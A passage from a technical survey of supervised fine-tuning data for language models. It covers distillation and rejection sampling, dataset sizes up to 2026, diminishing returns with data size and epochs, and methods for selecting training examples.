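Removing duplicate prompts at this point avoids generating unnecessary answers. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA pooled programming problems from several public collections, then looked for shared phrases and matching sample inputs and outputs. It discarded about 24% of the prompts as duplicates, leaving roughly 165,000. Test questions must also be removed, or benchmark scores will partly measure memorization. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of public reasoning datasets, examines this risk and how the datasets draw on one another, which can spread a test question from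 one set to many.

Next, the teacher answers each prompt, usually several times. Yang and colleagues obtained 4.2 million reasoning traces from their 165,000 programming prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The traces cover two programming languages, with and without tools.

Developers then filter the generated answers. If a problem had tests, the NVIDIA team kept only the traces that led to correct code. If it had none, they generally chose longer traces, assuming that these reflected more thorough analysis, which is a much weaker criterion. For open-ended questions, a reward model can score the answers. Meta already did this for Llama 2. It sampled several answers to each prompt from its largest model, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the smaller models on those answers.

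Sampling repeatedly and keeping only good answers is called rejection sampling. If the teacher solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 76% chance of producing at least one correct answer in four attempts. The filtered dataset can therefore be more accurate than the teacher, and a model can even improve by training on its own best answers. Hard problems remain scarce in the dataset, though. If the teacher succeeds only 2% of the time, 16 attempts per problem will yield a correct answer for only about 28% of such problems.

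Training data for agents needs more elaborate checks. An agent is a model that works through many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Each training example is the record of a whole run, called a trajectory. *SKT* (2026) describes a way to produce trajectories in which the model must consult written instructions, called skills, to do a task. A teacher model attempts the task in a real working environment. A program checks that the run ended normally and earned full marks, and that the teacher opened the skills. A language model then checks that the teacher read each skill before the step it was meant to guide and applied it correctly. If the run fails either check, the teacher starts again without seeing what went wrong. The first run to pass both checks goes into the dataset. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the task yields no example.

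### What later distillation says about the objection

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The most influential case since Gudibande and colleagues' paper is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers assembled about 800,000 SFT examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that about 600,000 of these were reasoning traces from rejection sampling. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model.

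The reasoning traces came from a checkpoint of the model itself, saved after a first round of reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the stages in order: a first, smaller round of SFT, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, SFT on the 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The long traces were therefore first a product of reinforcement learning and then became SFT data.

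DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to tune much smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, DeepSeek found that these models outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. Other groups soon tuned small models on their own collections of checked R1 traces, including the OpenThoughts data.

These students get more problems right, so they have copied more than style. The result is compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' findings because it meets their conditions for successful imitation. The students started from stronger base models, the dataset was far larger, and most of it concerned a few kinds of problem. A reasoning trace also contains the working that leads to an answer, so a student can learn the method from it. A ChatGPT reply from 2023 mostly contained the conclusion, which left the student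 to guess the method.

Part of the objection still holds. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts, using CL-bench, which measures how well a model can use new information in its prompt. Kimi-K3 had the highest score among the teachers, 27.0, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student. That student had picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning at length without reaching its teacher's level. The best student scored 22.8 and had a mid-ranked teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between teacher and student performance for agents that work through a command line.

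### What people could not supply

Cost is the most obvious reason for the move to synthetic data. Lambert described human-written datasets as costly and closely guarded, and guessed, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent at least $10–20 million on preference judgements for a single final model. But cost alone doesn't explain the change, since a company that could afford that much for judgements could have bought more human-written answers. Meta had concluded that people were more useful for judging answers than for writing them, and Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would put his whole data budget into preferences.

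By 2024 the limit that the Llama 2 team had described was a practical problem. Lambert wrote that synthetic instruction data was now better than what people could produce for most tasks. Meta was using its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones, and Apple had replaced human demonstrations with model completions in some areas.

Reasoning traces made it impractical for people to write the training data. Suppose a trace has 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. At 40 words a minute, typing it would take over an hour and a half. Typing 600,000 such traces would take one person about 470 working years, not counting the time needed to solve the problems. People also tend to write up a finished solution and leave out the false starts and checks that a reasoning model is supposed to learn.

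Agent trajectories pose a similar problem. An annotator would have to carry out each task through the same tools and in the same format as the model, and explain every step. A model does this as part of its ordinary output. Developers can also add requirements to synthetic tasks in bulk. Poolside found that over half of its agentic tasks earned no reward in reinforcement learning because the model broke some rule in its instructions before anyone assessed its code. In response, the company generated several versions of extra rules for each SFT task and had a teacher model follow them while solving the task.

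### Dataset sizes up to late 2026

The table keeps samples and tokens apart, because the recent recipes often report only one of them.

| Recipe | Year | Who wrote the completions | Samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | contractors | about 13,000 prompts | – |
| Self-Instruct | 2022 | a model | about 52,000 | – |
| Alpaca | 2023 | a model | 52,000 | – |
| LIMA | 2023 | people | 1,000 | 750,000 |
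| *Llama 2* | 2023 | contractors | 27,540 | – |
| No Robots | 2023 | people | about 10,000 | – |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | people and models | 939,344 prompts | about 300 million |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | mostly its own earlier checkpoint | about 800,000 | – |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 2026 | models | about 26.6 million | at most 550 billion over the whole run |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2* | 2026 | mostly models | – | 40 billion per epoch, up to three epochs |
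| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 2026 | models | – | 330 billion over the whole run |

The Nemotron-Cascade 2 figures come from adding up what Yang and colleagues list for each subject. General chat accounts for about 10.6 million samples, mathematics and coding for a little over 5 million each, science for 2.7 million, agent work for 1.8 million and safety for only 4,000. The token figure is an upper limit because training took 33,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and the model went through some data more than once. Sample counts can be a poor guide to the amount of text. One set of 160,000 long-document examples makes up only 0.6% of the Nemotron-Cascade 2 samples, but at an average of 128,000 tokens each, it comes to about 20 billion tokens, as much as the whole Olmo 3 reasoning set.

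Prompt counts have grown more slowly than sample counts, at least where Yang and colleagues report both. Their 4.2 million programming traces come from 165,000 prompts, and their 816,000 mathematical proof samples come from 98,000 problems. So a set of 26 million samples doesn't directly contradict Lambert's advice that a million prompts are enough.

Poolside specialised Laguna in coding, and about three quarters of the model's SFT tokens are coding trajectories, some with reasoning and some without. Most of the rest are meant to keep the model from forgetting its other skills. Pretraining data and instruction data are no longer clearly separate, since an earlier stage, which Poolside calls mid-training, had already included about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and agent examples. The 40 billion SFT tokens therefore understate how much instruction data Poolside used.

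*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models and departs furthest from the older pattern. Its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on about 550 times as many SFT tokens as the Tülu 3 models, and its SFT came after reinforcement learning. The team first trained separate specialists with reinforcement learning and merged them into one model, then looked for its remaining weaknesses and aimed the SFT data at those. Two smaller models were trained in the same order, with 250 billion SFT tokens each. Two mid-sized ones had 270 billion tokens of SFT and no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no SFT.

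On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the largest model scored 37.8% before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after the merge and 70.2% after SFT, the last stage. Before post-training, the model got stuck in 12.9% of runs, repeatedly sending interrupt or exit commands. Reinforcement learning changed the form of these loops but not their frequency, and they disappeared during SFT. The reinforcement learning included no command-line tasks, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the two methods.

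The K2 Team also took the unusual step of training its largest model on all the trajectories, successful or not, for the first 280 billion tokens. It then restricted training to the correct ones for the last 50 billion, as the learning rate fell. Lambert's reassurance that later stages recover from some noise doesn't apply to this recipe, because SFT comes last and any repair has to happen within it.

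OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many prompts, samples or tokens they use in SFT for their current models, which models write the completions, how much human writing remains, or how they filter the data. InstructGPT's figure of 13,000 prompts dates from before ChatGPT. In 2024 Lambert could offer only rumours about training data in general, such as one that OpenAI was training its next models on 50 trillion largely synthetic tokens. The open recipes may be a poor guide to what these companies do, because NVIDIA, Poolside and the K2 Team could all use a strong teacher model built by someone else, while a company with the strongest model has to get its best examples from its own models or from people.

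## At what size do returns diminish?

Developers who train on 26 million samples may not need that many. "Diminishing returns" can mean that each added example helps less than the one before, or that more examples no longer help at all. These two situations call for different decisions.

Suppose a model's score $S$ follows a power law in the number of training examples $D$, like the ones that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted on up to 10,000 examples:

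$$S \propto D^{0.1}$$

Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{0.1}$, about 1.07, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by $100^{0.1}$, about 1.58. The curve below is for a model that scores 40% after 1,000 examples.

| Examples | Score | Gain from the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 0.5 points |
| 100,000 | 63.4% | 0.06 points |
| 1,000,000 | 79.8% | 0.008 points |
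| 10,000,000 | 100.5% | – |

Returns per example fall from the start, so there is no particular size at which they begin to diminish. Someone who pays people for each example would stop early, while someone who can cheaply generate ten times as much data might continue for much longer.

The last row is impossible, so the curve has to bend before it gets there. Real curves usually bend well short of 100%, because some test questions have wrong reference answers and others are beyond the base model whatever its tuning data. A more realistic formula applies the power law to the error $E$ and adds a floor $E_\infty$ that no amount of data removes:

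$$E(D) = E_\infty + A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

With an error floor of 20% and an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.3, a model that gets 40% right after 1,000 examples gets 60% after 10,000, 70% after 100,000 and 75% after a million. Each tenfold increase brings half the gain of the previous one. On a test with a margin of error of six points, models trained on 100,000 and a million examples would look equally good. The size at which a curve seems to flatten therefore depends on the precision of the test as well as on the data.

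### Narrow tasks and software agents

The plateau with the fewest examples comes from a very narrow task. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o to write out the main themes of interviews with parents of children with a rare heart defect. They trained copies on 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples, and had GPT-4o compare each copy's themes with a baseline's. The win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples and little after that.

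The test was too coarse to rule out later gains, since a win rate of 70% over 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about nine points. The training set is a bigger problem. People wrote only ten themes, and the team had language models paraphrase each one into 30 versions. The 300 examples therefore contained ten different ideas, and the larger sets presumably contained more rewordings of the same ten. The result shows how many paraphrases are useful, but very little about how many different examples the task needs.

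Software repair is a much harder task, and returns diminish later. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to work as an agent. They used trajectories from two stronger models, keeping only those that ended in a fix that passed all the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, the share of problems solved rose from 6.2% with no training to 57.8% with about 60,000 samples. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points, but the curve flattened beyond 48,000 samples. Training also shortened the average run from about 115 turns to 94.

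The flattening is weaker evidence of a plateau than it appears. Going from 48,000 to 60,000 samples is only about a third of a doubling, so even steady logarithmic growth would add little. Sampling error on 500 problems is also about two points, which could hide a small gain.

It is also unclear whether the 60,000 samples on Song and colleagues' scaling curve are all different trajectories. Their final selection for SFT had 12,567 trajectories, and they trained for five epochs, which makes 62,835 samples if repeats are counted. All the successful trajectories they list, before the main filtering, come to 52,845, so 60,000 different ones would be hard to find. They describe the curve as the effect of a growing training corpus. But if the samples include repeats, the curve flattened towards the end of the fourth epoch, and it measures the value of further passes instead of new data.

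### A broad mixture

Tülu 3 is the best test of a general-purpose set near Lambert's figure of a million prompts. Lambert and colleagues trained on subsamples of their 939,344 prompts, each with the same proportions of sources as the full set. The average score was still rising at the full set, and scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, improved a lot right up to that size. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew.

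The team also repeated its training with different random seeds, which helps show whether a rising average is just noise. Five runs of the eight-billion-parameter model on the full set gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so a one-point gain from extra data at that size is probably real. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a one-point gain there could easily be noise.

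The team's other experiments suggest why results differ between tests. When the team removed the 110,983 safety prompts, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores stayed roughly the same. Removing 100,000 real user conversations reduced the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 12.4 to 7.5. Removing the prompts generated from invented personas reduced the score on IFEval from 72.8 to 53.6. IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as "write three paragraphs", and only 29,980 of the persona prompts targeted that skill.

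A general SFT set is thus closer to several datasets, each with its own curve of diminishing returns, and a single number for the whole set obscures the differences between them. Thirty thousand prompts for a skill that the rest of the data barely covers can help far more than thirty thousand extra prompts spread across the whole mixture.

### Reasoning data, from 36,000 to 2.2 million samples

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on seven mathematics and code datasets ranging from 36,000 samples, split evenly between the two subjects, to 2.2 million. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers. The team kept the distribution of answer lengths similar across the datasets, so that larger ones didn't also have longer answers, and trained each model until its accuracy stopped improving.

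The first four sets had one answer per prompt and grew only by adding prompts. Adding 16,000 mathematics samples between the third and fourth sets raised the AIME24 score by four points. From the fifth set onward, the number of answers per prompt grew too. The last two sets had about the same prompts, but the last had nearly twice as many answers to each, and the score on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the competition, rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. The full collection has 383,000 prompts, with an average of nearly six answers each.

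To compare the two ways of growing, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

where $z$ is the average accuracy on two mathematics and two programming tests, $x$ is the number of prompts and $y$ is the number of answers per prompt. They standardised the two logarithms before fitting, so that each had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The result was $a = 4.831$ and $b = 2.635$, and the formula accounted for 98.9% of the variation in accuracy.

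Because of the standardisation, 4.831 is the gain from increasing $\log_2 x$ by one standard deviation across these seven sets, not the gain from doubling the prompts. The sets span about 3.4 doublings of prompts but only about 2.5 doublings of answers per prompt, so one standard deviation is probably a larger step for prompts, and their advantage per doubling is probably smaller than it appears from the two coefficients. The two effects are also hard to separate, because the fit has three adjustable constants but only seven data points, and the later sets increased both prompts and answers per prompt at once.

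A new prompt is probably still worth more than another answer to an old one, because it can introduce a new kind of problem, while another answer shows a different way to solve the same problem. But good new prompts eventually become hard to find, and more answers take only computing time, so Liu and colleagues recommend adding answers at that point. Guha and colleagues came to a similar view when they built the OpenThoughts dataset.

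Because the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, each doubling added about the same number of points. So for this seven-billion-parameter model, each additional example helped less, but the score did not plateau up to 2.2 million samples.

Results for larger models are less clear. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on 10,000 random R1 traces scored slightly higher on AIME24 than OpenThinker-32B, which was trained on 114,000 examples. The traces came from different collections, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but more than ten times the data brought no visible benefit. Larger models may need fewer demonstrations, or AIME24's 30 problems may be too few to show the difference.

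### What is left of the difference after reinforcement learning

SFT is rarely the last stage of training, so a gain from more data matters most if it lasts through the later stages. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics to the models trained on their fifth and seventh datasets. The gap between the two models' AIME24 scores shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6.

The team averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in each score and about one point in the difference between two scores. The remaining gap is therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The reinforcement learning settings mattered more. Starting from the same SFT model, the team varied the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's attempts during training. After the second stage of reinforcement learning, the AIME24 score was 64.6%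 at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6% at 0.85 and 65.3% at 1.0.

A comparison with the team's previous model suggests that the AIME24 results may make the pattern look simpler than it is. The previous model was trained with the same reinforcement learning method and data, but it started from an SFT model that DeepSeek had tuned from the same Qwen base on the 800,000 examples described earlier. The table gives the new model's lead over the previous model, in percentage points, before and after reinforcement learning.

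| Test | Lead after SFT | Lead after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME25 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (a student mathematics tournament) | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming problems) | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

The lead shrank on three tests and grew on the two newer competitions, which are less likely to have leaked into training data. DeepSeek's SFT data differed from the NVIDIA team's in its sources as well as its size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. It is still evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning wipes out any gain from a bigger SFT set.

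### Nine million samples

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger general-purpose set and tracks the model's scores during training. The Amazon team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. They combined 17 public datasets into 9.01 million samples and wrote no new answers.

General agent tasks, such as calling tools to answer a request, make up 39.6% of the samples but only 14.2% of the 27 billion tokens that count towards the loss. Together, mathematics and coding-agent tasks make up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of those tokens.

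Training ran for three epochs. Training loss fell from 0.84 at the first step to about 0.42 at the end of the first epoch, then dropped at each epoch boundary and ended at 0.34. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested it on AIME25, AIME26, GPQA (difficult science questions), and two tests of following exact instructions, IFEval and the harder IFBench. The scores flattened within the first epoch and changed only within the noise over the next two. The later drop in loss mostly reflects the model seeing the same examples again. The team started the next stage from a checkpoint saved at about 1.6 epochs.

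That checkpoint already did better on most of these tests than the official GLM-4.5-Air, which its original developers had fully post-trained. It still had two clear weaknesses.

| Test | After SFT | Official GLM-4.5-Air | Final Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 90.8 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| IFEval | 88.3 | 83.0 | 95.4 |
| IFBench | 57.8 | 33.6 | 76.9 |
| GPQA | 68.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-Challenge | 31.1 | 36.0 | 65.8 |

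Multi-Challenge tests whether a model keeps to its instructions over a long conversation. The team first ran it after two rounds of reinforcement learning, on reasoning and on coding, so the 31.1 in the table isn't a pure SFT score. The next round used about 27,000 prompts that targeted instruction following and raised the score to 55.8. The GPQA score rose from 68.2 to 73.5 in the first round, which used up to 121,000 problems in mathematics, science and logic. AIME scores fell by nearly three points in that round, which is less than one problem is worth.

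After SFT on nine million samples, the model was still poor at long conversations, and reinforcement learning on 27,000 well-chosen prompts fixed much of the problem. This suggests that adding more of a general mixture can stop helping while a model still has much room to improve. It doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was necessary, because the team never tried adding SFT data aimed at the same weakness, and Zhou and colleagues needed only 30 dialogues to improve LIMA's conversations.

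### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller dataset

The flat scores don't prove that Rufus-Air needed only a few million samples or fewer, mainly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it gradually, so that the model first learns quickly and then settles. Chang and colleagues lowered theirs along a cosine curve, from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to a tenth of that value by the end of the third epoch.

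On this schedule, the learning rate was still about 79% of its peak at the end of the first epoch. After the first million samples, about 260 steps into the run, it had hardly started to fall, so the checkpoint from that point is a model that has seen each sample once and hasn't yet settled. Someone with only a million samples would have lowered the rate all the way and probably made several passes over them, which would very likely have produced a better model.

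O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In all six comparisons at the learning rate they recommend, lowering the rate during training gave a lower loss on held-out examples than keeping it constant. The average difference was 0.045, more than five times the largest average gap they found between LoRA and training all the weights.

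*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by training more than 100 separate models, each to the end of its own schedule, and comparing only the finished ones. This takes far more compute than saving checkpoints, so few teams do it for large datasets.

Checkpoints from unfinished training usually make small datasets look worse than they are. Since Rufus-Air's early checkpoints already scored as well as its later ones, a smaller dataset might well have been enough for the skills the team tracked. But the tests covered only part of the data. The two kinds of agent task make up 46% of the samples, and none of the five tests involves using tools, so the model may have kept improving at agent work without any change in the curves. The measurements were also noisy: two identical runs of AIME25 on the same checkpoint differed by 4.6 points.

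### New examples or more passes over old ones

A developer who has run out of new examples can make more training passes over the old ones. Published advice ranges from one or two passes to eight.

O'Neill and colleagues compared repeating examples with adding new ones, using three datasets from business customers. They kept the total number of examples processed equal so that, for instance, two passes over 5,000 examples were compared with one pass over 10,000. Adding new examples gave a lower held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 different examples with the same number of passes, which also increases total training, lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average.

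They also tripled the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, with a single pass over each set. The held-out loss fell by about 20% on a leasing dataset and about 8% on a security dataset, and these reductions were almost the same for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. If the losses follow power laws, doubling the data would cut the loss by about 13% for leasing and 5% for security. Three sizes are too few to confirm the shape of the curve, but returns differed more between these two ordinary business datasets than between models of quite different sizes.

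Qi and colleagues tested the effects of more epochs and more examples separately, using one-billion-parameter models they had pretrained themselves. They trained on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1 to 32 epochs, and on 50,000 to 400,000 examples for one epoch. Mathematics scores rose steadily as the number of distinct examples increased to 400,000. Scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables, fluctuated and sometimes fell.

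The table sets out what each team found about repeated passes.

| Study | Training data | Performance on the trained tasks | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 5,000 examples of one customer task | judged quality held or rose through 8 epochs | held-out loss lowest by about 2 epochs; IFEval often fell |
| Qi and colleagues | 100,000 mathematics examples | rose until about 8 epochs | other reasoning peaked at 2 to 4 epochs |
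| Liu and colleagues | up to 2.2 million reasoning traces | rose until the fifth or sixth epoch | – |
| Chang and colleagues | 9.01 million mixed samples | flat within the first epoch | – |

Much of the disagreement disappears when each measure is considered separately. Repeated passes over the data keep improving a model at the task it is training on, or at least do no harm, for five to eight epochs. Held-out loss gets worse much sooner. InstructGPT and LIMA had already reported this pattern, with human ratings still improving as the loss got worse. The loss heavily penalises a model for being confident in one wording when the reference answer uses another, but a user may not mind the different wording.

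Repeated passes over the same data can weaken a model's other skills. When O'Neill and colleagues trained all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on customer-support data, its IFEval accuracy fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. That loss may be acceptable in a product that does only one job, but it would be serious in a general assistant. Qi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improves a model less after many passes over its SFT data.

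Liu and colleagues suggest that some overfitting helps with long reasoning traces because of exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each token from correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. A model that has learned the traces thoroughly may make fewer mistakes. They didn't test this explanation or report how the extra passes affected performance outside mathematics and code. The other two teams found the damage outside those two areas.

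This still leaves a difference between five or six useful epochs in one project and less than one in another. Part of the reason may be that Rufus-Air was already scoring about 90% on AIME, which left little room to improve, while the smaller model finished SFT at 62%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rufus-Air's IFBench score stayed flat at about 58% despite room to improve. The larger base model may have needed less training to learn what it could from the data. No one has trained both models on the same dataset for the same number of epochs, which would be the obvious way to find out.

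### How well a million prompts holds up

None of these experiments shows returns falling off at a million prompts, so they don't support the claim that "the returns diminish quickly" if it refers to a change near that size. Tülu 3 stopped just short of a million prompts, with its average score still rising. The NVIDIA team used 383,000 prompts and saw steady gains up to 2.2 million samples. Rufus-Air passed a million samples about a ninth of the way through its first epoch, when its learning rate was still too high for the checkpoint to be very informative.

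Lambert's more modest claim, that about a million prompts can prepare a model for excellent later training, is better supported. Liu and colleagues used well under half that number, and after reinforcement learning their model beat the other Qwen2.5 7B models in their comparison on several difficult tests. Their AIME24 result also suggests that later training can partly make up for a smaller SFT set, although their other scores show that it doesn't always do so. A specialised model probably needs fewer than a million prompts if each prompt has several good answers.

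The number of examples a general assistant needs depends mostly on how many different skills it has to learn. Tülu 3's 939,344 prompts include about 334,000 for mathematics, 142,000 for coding, 111,000 for safety and 30,000 for following exact instructions. Each skill has its own examples, and the total is near a million because of the skills the team chose to cover in 2024. Those skills did not include agent tasks, which alone account for 4.1 million samples in Rufus-Air's data two years later.

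## What makes a completion good, and does selecting the best beat using everything?

A developer with millions of candidate examples could train on all of them or try to pick out the best tenth. Picking only helps if the developer can recognise good examples. People often call instruction data "high-quality" without defining the term, which covers several properties that don't always occur together.

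| Property | A way to measure it | Where the measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | run tests, or compare the final answer with a reference | open-ended answers have no single reference |
| Length and detail | count tokens | padding counts as detail |
| Consistent style | check whether the answers share a source or a voice | a consistent style can be consistently bad |
| Difficulty | see how improbable the answer is to the model | wrong answers look difficult too |
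| Fit between teacher and student | train the student and test it | each check costs a training run |

### Sorting examples by simple measures

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, judged four simple measures by how well they predict the results of training. The measures were:

- the example's total length
- its response ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt
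- its semantic density, which is higher when the answer uses rarer words
- the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer, according to a small language model.

They sorted a dataset by one measure, cut it into thirds with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each third. Repeating this for each combination of two base models, two large collections of language tasks and four measures took 48 training runs.

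Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Models trained on the third of the data with the highest ratios were the best at predicting held-out answers. But when another language model graded the models' own answers, the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

Similarity between prompt and answer looked useful on one dataset, but on the other, FLAN, the middle third of examples by similarity gave the best results. About half of FLAN's examples with high response ratios fell in that third. After the team removed those examples and re-sorted the rest, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity hardly changed the results for response ratio.

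This result may reflect the quantity of answer text as much as its quality. The thirds had equal numbers of tokens, counting prompts and answers together, but the model learns mainly from the answers. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, examples with 100-token prompts and 300-token answers supply 7,500 answer tokens, while examples with 300-token prompts and 5-token answers supply about 160. The third with the highest answer-to-prompt ratios therefore gave the model far more to learn from. That is still a good reason for a developer paying for every token to prefer such examples, but it doesn't show that their answers are better written. The experiment also used a single random seed and only a tenth of each dataset.

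### The same data can help one model and harm another

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained small models to do tasks in a command-line terminal. They built an SFT set of 16,496 runs by a teacher model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and a mixture of 327,299 samples that added four public datasets. They fine-tuned two student models on each set and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of similar tasks.

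| Student | SFT data | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | none | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,496 samples | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 327,299 samples | 16.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | none | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16,496 samples | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 327,299 samples | 31.3 | 16.9 |

On Terminal-Bench Lite, the larger mixture more than doubled the older model's score and cut the newer model's by a quarter. That drop is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The newer model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by less than the noise.

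The team suspects that the teachers behind the public datasets were too weak, but the teacher for the largest dataset, which makes up almost three quarters of the mixture, was probably stronger than the student. That teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, has scored 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Qwen 3.5 9B scored 21.0% in the team's own tests, though the setups differ. Qwen 3.6 27B was certainly stronger than the student, and its runs didn't help the newer student either. As with Kimi-K3 and its student, the teachers' scores were a poor guide to the results. Qwen 3.5 9B may already have had good habits, which the new examples replaced with worse ones.

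A more controlled experiment kept the prompts nearly the same and varied which model generated the answers. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned fresh copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of answers to mathematics problems, and on mixtures of the two. One set had about 15,600 answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. The other had about 14,500 answers from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems. Both sets had one answer per problem, and every final answer was correct.

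| Who wrote the answers | Mathematics (average of 5 tests) | Planning | BBH (mixed reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 42.7 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| The student after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 58.0 | 33.8 | 19.4 |
| 70% the trained student, 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 21.3 |

In mathematics, the source of the answers hardly mattered. Across 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning, training on answers from the student's own trained version gave a higher average score than training on answers from the stronger model, and the 70/30 mixture gave the highest. Both sets contained only correct answers, so correctness can't explain the difference.

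The advantage isn't uniform, since Qwen3-14B's answers worked better on BBH. Part of it also comes from formatting. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and a model that scores 1.1% is almost certainly failing to give its answer in the form the marking software requires. That is a real fault, but much less serious than losing the ability to reason.

A likely reason for the overall result is that the student already assigns fairly high probability to answers written by its own trained version, so training on them disrupts less of what it has learned. DeepSeek similarly took R1's reasoning traces from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The drawback is that the developer has to run reinforcement learning before making the SFT data.

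Strong teachers can still help. Replacing Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's improved the s1 model by more than 20 points. A strong teacher seems most useful when the student can't yet do the task, as with Qwen 3 8B on terminal tasks.

### How selection methods work

Most selection methods give each example a score and keep the highest. They differ mainly in what they score.

**Grading by a model.** AlpaGasus is the simplest case. According to *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), it uses GPT-3.5 to grade every example in the Alpaca dataset from 1 to 5 and keeps only those that score at least 4.5, about 9,000 of 52,000. The result depends on the grader, which may miss errors or favour a certain style.

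**Instruction-following difficulty.** This score, IFD for short, measures how little the prompt helps a model predict the answer. It uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, define it for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ as

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

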